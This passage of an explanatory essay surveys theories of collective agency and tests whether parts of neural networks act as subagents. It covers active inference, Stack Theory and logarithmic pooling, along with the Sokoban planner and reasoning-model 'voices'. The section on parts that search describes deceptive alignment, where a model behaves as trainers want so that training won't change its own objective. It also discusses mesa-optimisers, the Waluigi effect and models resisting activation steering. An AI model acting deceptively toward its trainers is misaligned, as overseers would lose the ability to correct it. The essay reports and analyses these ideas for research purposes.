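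A cult shows why the second requirement is difficult. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told interviewer Daniel Filan that cult members seem to lose agency to the group yet approve of what they are doing. Their preferences match the cult's, so comparing preferences alone reveals no problem. Existing tools don't handle this well. Theories of voting describe how members influence the group, but not how the group changes its members. In markets, influence runs both ways, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do, but cult members interact in more ways than buying and selling.

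A theory also has to specify when a group counts as an agent. Kulveit's working answer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat something as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires gives short, useful predictions. Like Levin's similar standard, this could wrongly count light as an agent, because light seems to "save time" when it bends in water.

A commenter on Kulveit's post suggested a stricter standard, that the group's choice must be the single best one for some goal and set of beliefs. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who expects the opponent to exploit anything predictable. But it can't be the single best choice for the pair, because two tosses make four outcomes equally likely, and whatever its goal, the pair would do at least as well by choosing the best of the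 four. So by this standard the pair has no goal, even though each player can have one.

### Coalitions that share a cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants a theory of agents to be scale-free, meaning that the same rules apply to a country, a person, and a person's competing desires. A theory with different rules for each layer would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

He calls his own approach coalitional agency. It starts from a problem with the standard view that a rational group maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each person's utility is proportional to the amount of cake they get. No choice of weights makes the group prefer five cakes each. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, each cake adds more to the average when Alice gets it, so she gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between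 all divisions, and the smallest incentive could make it favour either person.

The trouble comes partly from the example, because a weighted average can favour sharing if each extra cake is worth a little less than the last. Ngo accepts this, but says that averaging still rewards members for lying about their preferences. He suggests that groups should instead adopt procedures that each member does best by following, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A single mind might use prediction markets to combine its parts' expectations, auctions to choose between plans, and votes to decide on values. Ngo hasn't yet turned this tentative programme into a full mathematical theory.

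### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living things in general. The theory treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it senses. A person who expects to be holding a cup but isn't can either revise the expectation or pick up the cup.

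Free energy measures this mismatch. If o is the sensory input, s is the hidden state of the outside world, p is the system's model and q is the set of probabilities that its internal state encodes, then

F = KL(q ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. So the first term is the gap between q and the best conclusion the model allows, and the second is large when the input is unlikely under the model.

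Suppose a lizard's model gives a 90 percent chance of being in the sun and a 10 percent chance of being in the shade. In the model, its skin is cold 10 percent of the time in the sun and 90 percent of the time in the shade. The lizard's skin is now cold. Under the model, the overall probability of cold skin is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

- If q still gives a 90 percent chance of sun, F is 2.08.
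- Given cold skin, sun and shade are equally likely. Changing q to match lowers F to 1.71, which is −ln 0.18. No further change in q can lower it.
- If the lizard walks into the sun and its skin warms up, F can fall to 0.20, which is −ln 0.82.

The expectation of sun works as a goal because the lizard acts to make it true. But if experience could revise all its expectations, the lizard might come to expect cold skin and stay in the shade. Kulveit explained to Filan that theorists prevent this with "fixed priors", expectations that experience doesn't revise, such as a normal body temperature. A fixed prior is a set-point, so active inference can describe the kind of error correction that a thermostat or a cell performs.

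To extend the theory to parts and wholes, researchers define a system's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of the system from the outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't improve predictions about the inside. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't affect, and active states, which the outside doesn't affect. A cell has a blanket, an organ has a larger one around many cells, and the organism has one around its organs. The same mathematics applies at each level, which satisfies Kulveit's first requirement.

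Critics object that blankets are too easy to find. In a row of ten cells where each cell's state depends only on its immediate neighbours, any stretch of cells has a blanket, consisting of the cells next to its ends. Fifty-one of these stretches leave at least one cell outside both the stretch and its blanket, and the definition does not identify any one of them as an agent.

The full theory also requires the system to keep returning to its usual states while using a supply of energy, which excludes a marble in a bowl. A candle flame still seems to qualify, because it keeps its shape by burning wax and its surface separates the hot gas from the air. A stricter reading, in which influence through each part of the blanket runs only one way, would exclude the flame. But it would also exclude many cells, which are clear cases of living agents, because some ion channels in a cell's membrane respond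 both to the voltage inside and to molecules outside.

Ramstead and colleagues say only that the internal states within a Markov blanket look "as if" they encode beliefs about the outside, and they allow that these beliefs may be about things that don't exist. This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful for deciding whether a tissue really compares its shape with a target. Kulveit favours active inference as a starting point but wonders whether trying to explain all living things with it goes too far.

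The theory also explains little about conflict. In Ramstead and colleagues' simulations, groups of neurons jointly encoded a stimulus, but all of them shared the same kind of model. Ngo similarly objects that active inference lets an agent compete with other agents but treats the agent's own parts as cooperative, which makes one level special.

### Bennett's Stack Theory

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024, revised January 2026), Bennett asks where in a system adaptation can happen. In a typical AI system, the software learns while the chip and its instruction set stay fixed, whereas in a body, cells and organs adapt as well. He concludes that biological systems are more intelligent, but only in the sense that they need less data and energy to adapt.

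A policy in his theory is a set of constraints on what a system does. Its weakness is the number of ways to complete it by adding compatible constraints or adding none. Suppose three statements describe a room: the lamp is on, the door is open, and the heater is on. Any combination is possible. A policy that requires only the lamp to be on has a weakness of 4, because one can add the door, the heater, both, or neither. A policy that also requires the door to be open has a weakness of 2.

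Bennett argues that if two policies fit past experience equally well, the weaker one is more likely to work in new situations, because it commits the system to less. He reports that in earlier experiments a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110 to 500 percent.

His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, links the weakness of policies at neighbouring levels. Let w be the weakness of the policy in use at one level, and W the weakness of the weakest correct policy at the level above. Then

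W ≤ 2^w

The proof works by counting. The theory assumes that the upper level can express only distinctions that the lower policy leaves open. If the lower policy has four completions, the upper level has at most four basic statements, which form at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so no upper-level policy can have more than 16 completions. If the lower policy also requires the door to be open, it has only two completions, and the limit drops to 2² = 4. The theorem also assumes that each level has finitely many basic statements and that the lower policy is correct for its own task.

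The Law of the Stack sets an upper bound on adaptability at higher levels, so freedom at lower levels permits that adaptability but doesn't produce it. Cells with no constraints would have the weakest possible policy, but they wouldn't form an organ.

The theorem also probably doesn't show what Bennett wants it to show about computers. A level can stay fixed and still allow many possibilities, as a chip's unchanging instruction set allows an enormous number of programs. The limit also rises so quickly that it may seldom matter. With 300 completions at the level below, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. To show that fixed hardware holds back present AI, Bennett would need evidence that real systems come close to the limit.

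The same problem affects Bennett's link to active inference. He shows that if all the futures in which a system survives are equally likely, lowering free energy means keeping more of them open. Suppose there are 1,024 such futures. If the lower policy has three completions, the upper level can keep at most eight open, so free energy can't fall below log₂ 1024 − 3 = 7 bits. Ten completions are enough to lower that minimum to zero.

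### When the parts have no policy in common

Stack Theory has a more useful account of how a group can lose its common purpose. Each part has a set of policies that are correct for its own task, and a collective policy is one that belongs to every part's set. Suppose that three cells can each accept some of five arrangements for the tissue, which we can call a to e:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Shared by all |
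|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | a, b, c | b, c, d | b, c, e | b, c |
| Cell 1 restricted | a, c | b, c, d | b, c, e | c |
| Cell 2 restricted | a, b, c | b, d | b, c, e | b |
| Both restricted | a, c | b, d | b, c, e | none |

Under either restriction alone, the cells still have an acceptable arrangement in common, but under both together they have none. Each cell still has acceptable arrangements of its own, and some pairs can still cooperate, because cells 1 and 3 share c and cells 2 and 3 share b. Bennett calls such a subset a splinter and compares the situation to cancer, though he says this is only an analogy.

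Levin suggests that in cancer, cells start acting on their own when they lose contact with their neighbours' signals, whereas in Bennett's model they do so because the demands on them are too strict to satisfy together. If Levin is right about a particular tumour, restoring communication between the cells should help. If the cause is too much constraint, restoring communication could make the tumour worse, and relaxing some of the demands should help instead.

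The intersection shows whether a collective policy exists but not how the parts would find it. Two friends may both be happy to eat at the same restaurant but stay home because neither suggests it.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome with a higher probability is one the agent favours more. To form a superagent, they combine the distributions by logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the pool is

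P(o) = (1/Z) P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two agents with equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling. The result is another probability distribution, so the superagent is the same type of object as its members and can join a larger pool.

An agent's welfare is its expected log score, the average of ln Pᵢ(o) over the outcomes that occur, where Pᵢ is the agent's own probability distribution. An agent gains from joining the group if this average is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow Pᵢ.

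Suppose two friends are choosing between the beach and the mountains. One gives the beach a probability of 0.8 and the mountains 0.2, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Another pair can also choose a lake. Both prefer the lake, but each has a different second choice and almost rules out the remaining option.

| Own distribution | Pool | Score alone | Score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.57, 0.43) | −0.50 | −0.82 |
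| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.57, 0.43) | −0.61 | −0.84 |
| (0.299, 0.7, 0.001) | (0.024, 0.953, 0.024) | −0.62 | −0.53 |
| (0.001, 0.7, 0.299) | (0.024, 0.953, 0.024) | −0.62 | −0.53 |

Both members of the first pair lose, while both members of the second gain, because each nearly vetoes the other's second choice and the pool concentrates on the lake.

Lee and colleagues prove general versions of these results:

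- With two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't form a pool in which one gains and the other doesn't lose. An agent gains only if the pool leans further toward its favourite than it does itself, and the pool always lies between the two agents.
- With three or more outcomes, groups of any size can exist in which every member gains.
- If the group simply averages its members' probabilities, it's impossible for some to gain without others losing. In the lake example, averaging would lower both scores to −1.47, because each friend's worst option would have a 15 percent chance.
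- Some sets of agents can't all gain, whatever their weights.
- If a superagent can be divided into members who all gain, so can any superagent with sufficiently similar probabilities.

Members may consist of subagents. If a member's subagents pool to exactly its distribution and divide its weight between them, replacing the member with its subagents leaves the larger pool unchanged. But the subagents can lose even when the member gains. Suppose the friend with the distribution (0.299, 0.7, 0.001) has two competing desires of equal weight, with distributions of roughly (0.629, 0.368, 0.002) and (0.096, 0.903, 0.0003), which pool to the friend's own. When the friend joins the pair, the friend's score rises from −0.62 to −0.53, but the first desire's score falls from −0.67 to −1.11 and the second's from −0.32 to −0.34.

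A benefit to one level is therefore not evidence that the level below benefits. Kulveit hoped for this kind of result, since it can describe an organisation that benefits from a merger that harms its staff.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be divided into any number of different subagents. A fair coin, for example, is the pool of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and also of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). So we can't tell from the behaviour of the whole which division is real, or whether there are any subagents at all. Markov blankets have a similar limitation, since their mathematics also applies to agents without identifying them.

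### Is log score a fair measure of welfare?

Lee and colleagues choose log score partly because language models train on it. A model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. But this rewards the model for predicting its training text, not for bringing about the text it considers likely. A doctor can correctly predict that a patient will die without wanting it. So the training objective is weak evidence that probabilities measure what a part of a network favours.

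Even if they do, an agent's own distribution is usually not the one that gives it the highest log score, because it would score higher if its favourite outcome always happened. Suppose an animal spends 70 percent of its time feeding and almost all the rest sleeping. By this measure, feeding 95 percent of the time could make it better off. That makes sense if the probabilities represent how strongly it prefers each activity, but not if it needs a mixture of activities.

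The paper's own formula for the change in welfare shows how much depends on this:

change = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For the friends who choose the lake, the pool is less spread out than their own distributions, which adds 0.40 to each score. The pool also differs from their own distributions, which subtracts 0.31, so the net gain is 0.09. If an agent wants the mixture itself, only the pool's difference from the agent's own distribution should count, and then no agent could gain by joining a pool.

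The comparison with being alone is also questionable for living things, because it assumes that an agent outside the group would get outcomes in line with its own distribution. A liver cell outside the body would usually die, so it may be better off inside even if the body overrides most of what it would otherwise do.

Logarithmic pooling also rewards exaggeration, which is the problem Ngo raises about weighted averages. If the friend in the first pair who favours the beach claimed probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the pool would give the beach 0.74. The friend's true score would then rise from −0.82 to −0.58. The theory assumes that the agents' real distributions enter the pool, so it describes a group whose members can't misrepresent themselves.

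### Strengthening one subagent can strengthen its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a helpful persona reportedly makes it easier to push into a hostile one. They call the helpful component Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after Nintendo characters. They argue that if Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, something must offset the change, possibly a rise in Waluigi's weight.

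Suppose Luigi pushes some behaviour up by 1 unit, Waluigi pushes it down by 1, and a neutral component has no effect. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, raising Waluigi's by 0.1 and lowering the neutral component's by 0.2 keeps the behaviour the same. But if there is a second helpful component just like Luigi, lowering that component's weight by 0.1 also keeps the behaviour the same, without changing Waluigi's weight.

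The theorem's general form allows for this second possibility. Its special case, in which Waluigi's weight must rise, assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed component and that none of the others loses weight. These assumptions can't both hold if behaviour stays nearly constant. The weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no other component loses any, Waluigi must lose weight rather than gain it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for an offsetting change, but doesn't prove that Waluigi provides it.

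The paper also proves that, when the model may be changed only slightly, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Lee and colleagues caution that these components needn't correspond to identifiable circuits or personas in a real network.

### How the theories fit living tissue

Each theory represents a different part of Levin's claim:

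| Theory | A part's goal | How the whole can steer it | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | An expectation that learning doesn't revise | By changing what the part expects | Conflict among parts |
| Stack Theory | A set of acceptable policies | By removing options | Costs and error correction |
| Logarithmic pooling | A distribution over outcomes | By adding its own preferences to the pool | Sensors and change over time |

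Of the three theories, active inference is the closest to Powers's hierarchy, in which a higher control loop sets the reference value of a lower one. It is the only one with sensing and correction built in, so it best describes a cell that returns to its normal volume.

Stack Theory fits the idea that a body should avoid micromanaging its cells, since each unnecessary instruction reduces what the tissue can do. But a policy in the theory is either acceptable or not, so the theory can't represent a signal that makes one path slightly harder than another. Such signals are central to the idea of deforming an option space.

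Logarithmic pooling handles such signals well. In the two-valley model with random jostling, the unit is most often in low places. Tilting the landscape multiplies the probability of each position by a factor that grows toward the right. Pooling also multiplies probabilities, so the tilt acts much like another member of the pool. But the theory doesn't describe how the unit gets from one valley to the other, or whether it would correct an error on the way.

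None of the three theories explains why cells that share signals through gap junctions would acquire an anatomical goal. The theorist also has to supply the target, as an expectation, a list of correct outputs or a distribution.

Flatworms might allow a direct test of pooling. Pieces of cryptic worms regrow one head or two at random, so researchers could join tissue from two kinds of worms and count how many of the joined pieces regrow two heads. Suppose pieces from one kind regrow two heads 1 percent of the time, and pieces from the other do so 50 percent of the time. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling predicts two heads in about 9 percent of the joined pieces. If each joined piece instead behaved like one kind or the other, with equal chance, the figure would be about 25 percent. The weights are unknown, so researchers would have to estimate them from one combination of worms and use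 them to predict the results of another.

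## Parts of a trained neural network: subroutines or subagents?

Researchers can record and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas they can't directly observe what each tissue in a flatworm favours. This makes networks useful for studying whether a part is a subroutine or a subagent. For each input, a network passes numbers called activations through a series of layers. Its weights are the strengths of its connections. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score for how bad the outputs are. Nobody designs most of the resulting parts, so any goals they might have would be by-products of training.

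### The worry about parts that search

The AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described this worry in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can fail because its parts work against each other, and the paper calls the problem of preventing this "subsystem alignment." Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the tracking part becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it could raise its score by corrupting them. Demski and Garrabrant were especially concerned about search. Someone who searches a vast set of programs for one that does well on a task may find a program that itself searches, but for something else that happened to accompany success on the task.

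Hubinger and colleagues applied this to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that runs its own search, and inner alignment for the problem of matching its objective to the training objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why training might produce such a model. When inputs vary widely, searching for a good answer each time can work better than memorising an answer for each one. But the model's objective only has to agree with the loss on the training data. If all the dogs in the training photographs are white, a model can learn to label white animals as dogs, and a model that searches can acquire the wrong objective in the same way. A model with its own objective and information about its training might also behave as its trainers want so that training doesn't change that objective, which is called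 deceptive alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues warned that a mesa-optimiser is normally the whole trained network, not a small agent inside it. They describe a mismatch between a network and the process that trained it. Subsystem alignment also covers mismatches between the parts of a single agent, which are closer to the case of a cell in a body.

Hartl and colleagues describe parts with their own goals as normal in biology and useful to the body, whereas the alignment literature treats them as accidents that designers would like to prevent. One reason for the difference is that a body keeps steering its cells for as long as it lives, while a network's training usually ends before people start using it. If the network's objective then turns out to be wrong in new conditions, the loss no longer corrects it.

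To count as a subagent, a part of a network needs its own error variable and a way to compensate for disturbances. The alignment worry applies only if the part's goal can also diverge from the whole network's.

### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Its designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model of what each move does.

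To look for plans, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the 8×8 board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square, but it predicted far better than a probe that used the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they proved unworkable. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

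Bush and colleagues then changed the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In each level they changed the activations by adding numbers that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. For comparison, they also added random numbers of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

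| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results with random numbers varied greatly between attempts, but the plans clearly guide the agent. The researchers re-marked the short route as unused at every step, so their results don't show whether the network would have gone back to that route after a single change.

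Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. In a channel for pushing right, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right. Certain weights extend each route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative number appears at its end, and the same weights carry that number back along the route, weakening it so that another can form. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

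When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

The negative number at a wall is the best candidate for an error signal. When the researchers made it positive in one level, the network drew a route through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a route was about to weaken. The change prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in channels for moves far in the future, and 48.9 percent in channels for moves coming up soon. So the network does more than follow a fixed list of moves, because it detects bad routes and replaces them. Bush and colleagues also report that the network could plan in levels where walls appeared and disappeared.

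The network doesn't correct every kind of error. It was trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger boards the numbers fade along a long route until the plan fails. Nothing in the network restores them, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to strengthen some of the weights themselves.

The researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser, and they found that its objective differs from its reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so training favours short routes. But the strength of a route in the channels doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because it takes less time to grow and connects first. In one test, the researchers gave the network two nearly finished routes, one 7 squares long and the other 13, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

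This is good evidence that a network's objective can differ from its training reward, but not that a part can oppose the rest of its network. Taufeeque and colleagues think the output that predicts future reward probably counts the squares in the plan, so the network may represent length after all. But that output is used in training and doesn't choose moves, so nothing in the network was steering it toward the shorter route. The planner also takes up most of the network, 59 of its 96 channels, so it seems more accurate to call the network a simple agent that plans than to say it contains one.

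### Steering a network from the inside

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built a system with a clearer division into levels. They first trained a base model to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The experts moved on a grid in one version and controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in another. The training data had no labels for where an expert was going, but on the grid, a linear probe could predict this from the base model's activations, with more accuracy as the expert got further along.

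The researchers then froze the base model, so that its weights could no longer change, and trained a small controller for each destination. If e is the list of activations in a middle layer and U is the controller's table of numbers, the controller replaces e with

e + Ue

When the controller for blue was switched on, the base model produced the actions needed to reach blue. The researchers got the model to complete longer journeys, with goals in orders that did not appear in training, by switching on several controllers in the right sequence.

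They also trained another network, the metacontroller, to produce controllers and decide when to switch, without labels for the destinations. At each step it combines a newly proposed setting with the previous one:

z(t) = β × z_new + (1 − β) × z(t − 1)

If β is close to 0, the old setting stays, and if β is close to 1, the new one replaces it. The researchers did not require β to take extreme values, but it usually did, and it jumped to 1 when the expert turned toward a new destination. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded journey, so it did not have to predict these turns. A later version had to work without access to what came next.

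This is much like the navigator and the helmsman. The controller has no error variable, since it is a fixed table of numbers that stays on until another replaces it. The base model makes the corrections, because it receives a new observation at every step and chooses its actions accordingly. The robot still reached its destinations when the researchers rearranged the destinations and walls. A stronger test of compensation would be to knock the robot sideways while a single controller stayed on.

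The levels can conflict only to a limited extent. If the metacontroller leaves the blue controller on when the task requires red, the base model will go to blue. But there is no sign that the base model acts to keep the blue controller on, as a part with its own lasting goal might.

Steering the base model this way made learning much easier. The researchers next rewarded the system only for completing an entire journey. Choosing actions at random succeeded about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn the task within a million episodes, but a system that tried different controllers learned it. Fields and Levin predict this kind of reduction in search for evolution.

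### Voices in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this working resembles a discussion between people with different points of view. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models, then had another language model judge the results. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain a question and its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective, than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base.

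The judge also divided the reasoning among different voices, and identified seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred. One voice suggested new wordings, and another objected that a suggestion had added "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original. The objecting voice looks like a part whose error variable is the difference in meaning between the original sentence and the new one.

However, the same network wrote every line, and the judge decided where one voice stopped and another began. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how the judge would treat one person arguing with themselves. Distinct voices also wouldn't show that the network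 has separate sets of goals, since a single novelist can write a quarrel between two characters.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay that draws on their study, describes what today's reasoning models produce as "a single conversation".

There is better evidence that a conversational style helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a pattern of activations associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" They tested it on 1,024 puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. They separately trained a small model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and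 conflicts became more common in its reasoning, but reconciliation hardly increased.

These results suggest that internal argument is useful to the model as a whole. They don't show that any voice has its own goal, because strengthening the pattern increased all the conversational behaviours together. To test the voice that objected to "deep-seated", researchers could delete its objections as the model wrote them. If the voice is a subagent, similar objections should keep returning in other words until the sentence is fixed. Researchers could then change the task to allow new ideas. If the objections continued anyway, the voice's goal would differ from that of the model as a whole.

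Language models can sometimes compensate for a disturbance to their activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations to push their answers off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the disturbance was still active. But it did this only 3.8 percent of the time, and smaller models did it less often. A few words on the right topic make it easier for a model to continue on that topic, but McKenzie and colleagues found that this doesn't fully explain the recovery. Training on examples of self-correction made recovery more common. The model corrects the relevance of its answer, so this is evidence that the whole model has a goal, not that a part of it has a different one.

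### How network parts differ from cells

Cells descend from organisms that lived alone, and in Levin's account a cancer cell returns to that way of life. Each cell also still has a metabolism to maintain. A channel in the Sokoban network has no earlier way of life to return to, and it needs no food or repair.

The characters that language models imitate are a partial exception. Lee and colleagues suggest that each writer or style in the training text can be treated as an outside agent whose writing the model learns to predict. The writers had goals before the model existed, but the model can learn to predict their writing without acquiring those goals.

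Another difference is that training adjusts all the parts of a network to lower the same loss. Suppose two parts produce the numbers a and b, the network's output is a + b, and the correct output is 10. The loss might be

(10 − a − b)²

Suppose a network has two parts that contribute the numbers a and b, and it is trained to make their sum 10. If a is 4 and b is 3, a small increase in either number lowers the loss by the same amount, so training raises both equally. If b is stuck at 3, training raises a to 7. Like cells that share stress through gap junctions, both parts change in response to a common error, whichever part caused it. But the training procedure makes the correction, so if damage lowers b from 3 to 1 after training stops, a stays at 7 and the output falls to 8.

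Training on a single loss doesn't rule out competition between parts, as the rival routes in the Sokoban network show. But training all the parts together can prevent a useful division into levels. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained their base model and metacontroller together instead of freezing the base model, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, and reinforcement learning with this system then failed. In this case at least, the lower level had to learn its skills before the higher level could make good use of them. That order is closer to the history of cells, which could regulate themselves long before they formed bodies. But this is only one design tested on simple tasks, and the researchers chose where to divide the system.

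The weights of most networks also stay fixed after training, while a cell can keep changing which genes are active. A network can still correct errors through its activations if its earlier results return to it as input. The Sokoban network keeps a memory from one step to the next, and a language model reads the text it has already written. But within a single pass through a typical language model, information moves only forward. A later layer can offset an earlier layer's mistake but can't send the result back for another attempt.

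Subagents are therefore more likely in systems with such loops, especially those built from separately trained parts. An AI agent that assigns work to other AI agents is one example.

### Does it help to call the parts agents?

Kulveit suggests that a trained AI might be composed of "smaller AIs" that track different things, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A commenter on his post objected that a group of agents is a poor model even of a human mind, and that the idea is more popular among computer scientists than neuroscientists. The commenter expected the components of the first AI systems with general, human-like abilities to differ in their capabilities and tendencies, but not to behave much like agents. Someone could still describe them as agents, but the description wouldn't be very useful.

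Kulveit replied that he expects the first such system to be composite in much the same way as a human mind. He also pointed out that a superagent can be weaker than its members. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has only a little agency.

Kulveit thinks a mathematical theory of subagents would help people specify how an AI's values should change over time. Trainers could tell a model in words to become less surprised by what it reads, or give it an exact formula for surprise. The verbal instruction depends on how the model represents the word "surprised", which may shift with heavy training. A formula avoids this problem, and he hopes a theory of subagents would make specifications of values more robust in the same way.

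This is a good reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't answer the objection, since the commenter denies that human minds are composite in the relevant sense. So far, the evidence from networks also fits the commenter's view better. The planner, the controllers and the voices do distinct jobs, but no experiment has shown any of them correcting errors to reach a goal that conflicts with the rest of the system. But these are only a few cases, and most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks. Behaviour alone can't settle the question either, because Lee and colleagues proved that many different sets of subagents can combine into the same whole.

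### An experiment on the Sokoban planner

The Sokoban network is a good test subject because researchers already know which channels hold its routes. They could make the agent stand still so that the board doesn't change, wait for a complete plan to form, and then alter the plan once. They would erase one square of a route in some trials, erase six in others, and in others replace the route with a different one that also works.

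If the channels only store the plan, the gaps should remain. If the network runs a fixed procedure that redraws the plan from the board, it should fill both gaps in the same amount of time and replace the substitute route with its usual one. If the network corrects errors, it should leave the intact squares alone, take longer to fill the larger gap, and keep the substitute route, because a working route contains no error.

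The researchers would also need to isolate the route channels from the rest of the network while supplying them with information about the board. The usual method is to replace the signals from other parts with substitute values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the conditions in which the remaining parts operate, so the standard score can rank a circuit below one of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. A cell in a dish presents a similar problem. Researchers could reduce the problem in the network by using signals recorded during ordinary play and relying only on results that hold with several kinds of substitute.

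To create a conflict, the researchers could freeze the route channels and retrain only the layers that choose moves, with a new reward for reaching an exit without touching any boxes. The agent might still push boxes sometimes, but this wouldn't show that the planner has a goal, because an old subroutine can also interfere with a new task. The researchers would therefore also add a steady signal that weakens the numbers along one box route. If the route faded in proportion to the signal and nothing replaced it, the planner would be a leftover subroutine. If the channels restored the route or built another around the weakened squares, they would be correcting errors toward a goal that isn't rewarded in the new task, and the planner would count as a subagent.

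## Steering AI subagents: objectives, rewards and instructions

Nobody designed the Sokoban network's planner, so researchers can only infer its goal from experiments. Engineers also deliberately build hierarchies in which one part of a system sets tasks and other parts carry them out. They can choose whether the upper part steers the lower ones by reward, by objective or by a list of steps.

### Managers that hide the larger goal

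In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a learning system organised like a feudal estate. Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it and rewards the sub-manager for completing that task. Only the lowest level acts in the world. The system follows two rules:

- Reward hiding: a sub-manager earns its reward by completing its own task, even if this does nothing for the manager's task. If it fails at its own task but happens to complete the manager's, it earns nothing.
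- Information hiding: a sub-manager receives its own task but not the manager's. In the other direction, the manager's superior learns whether the manager succeeded and at what cost, but not how.

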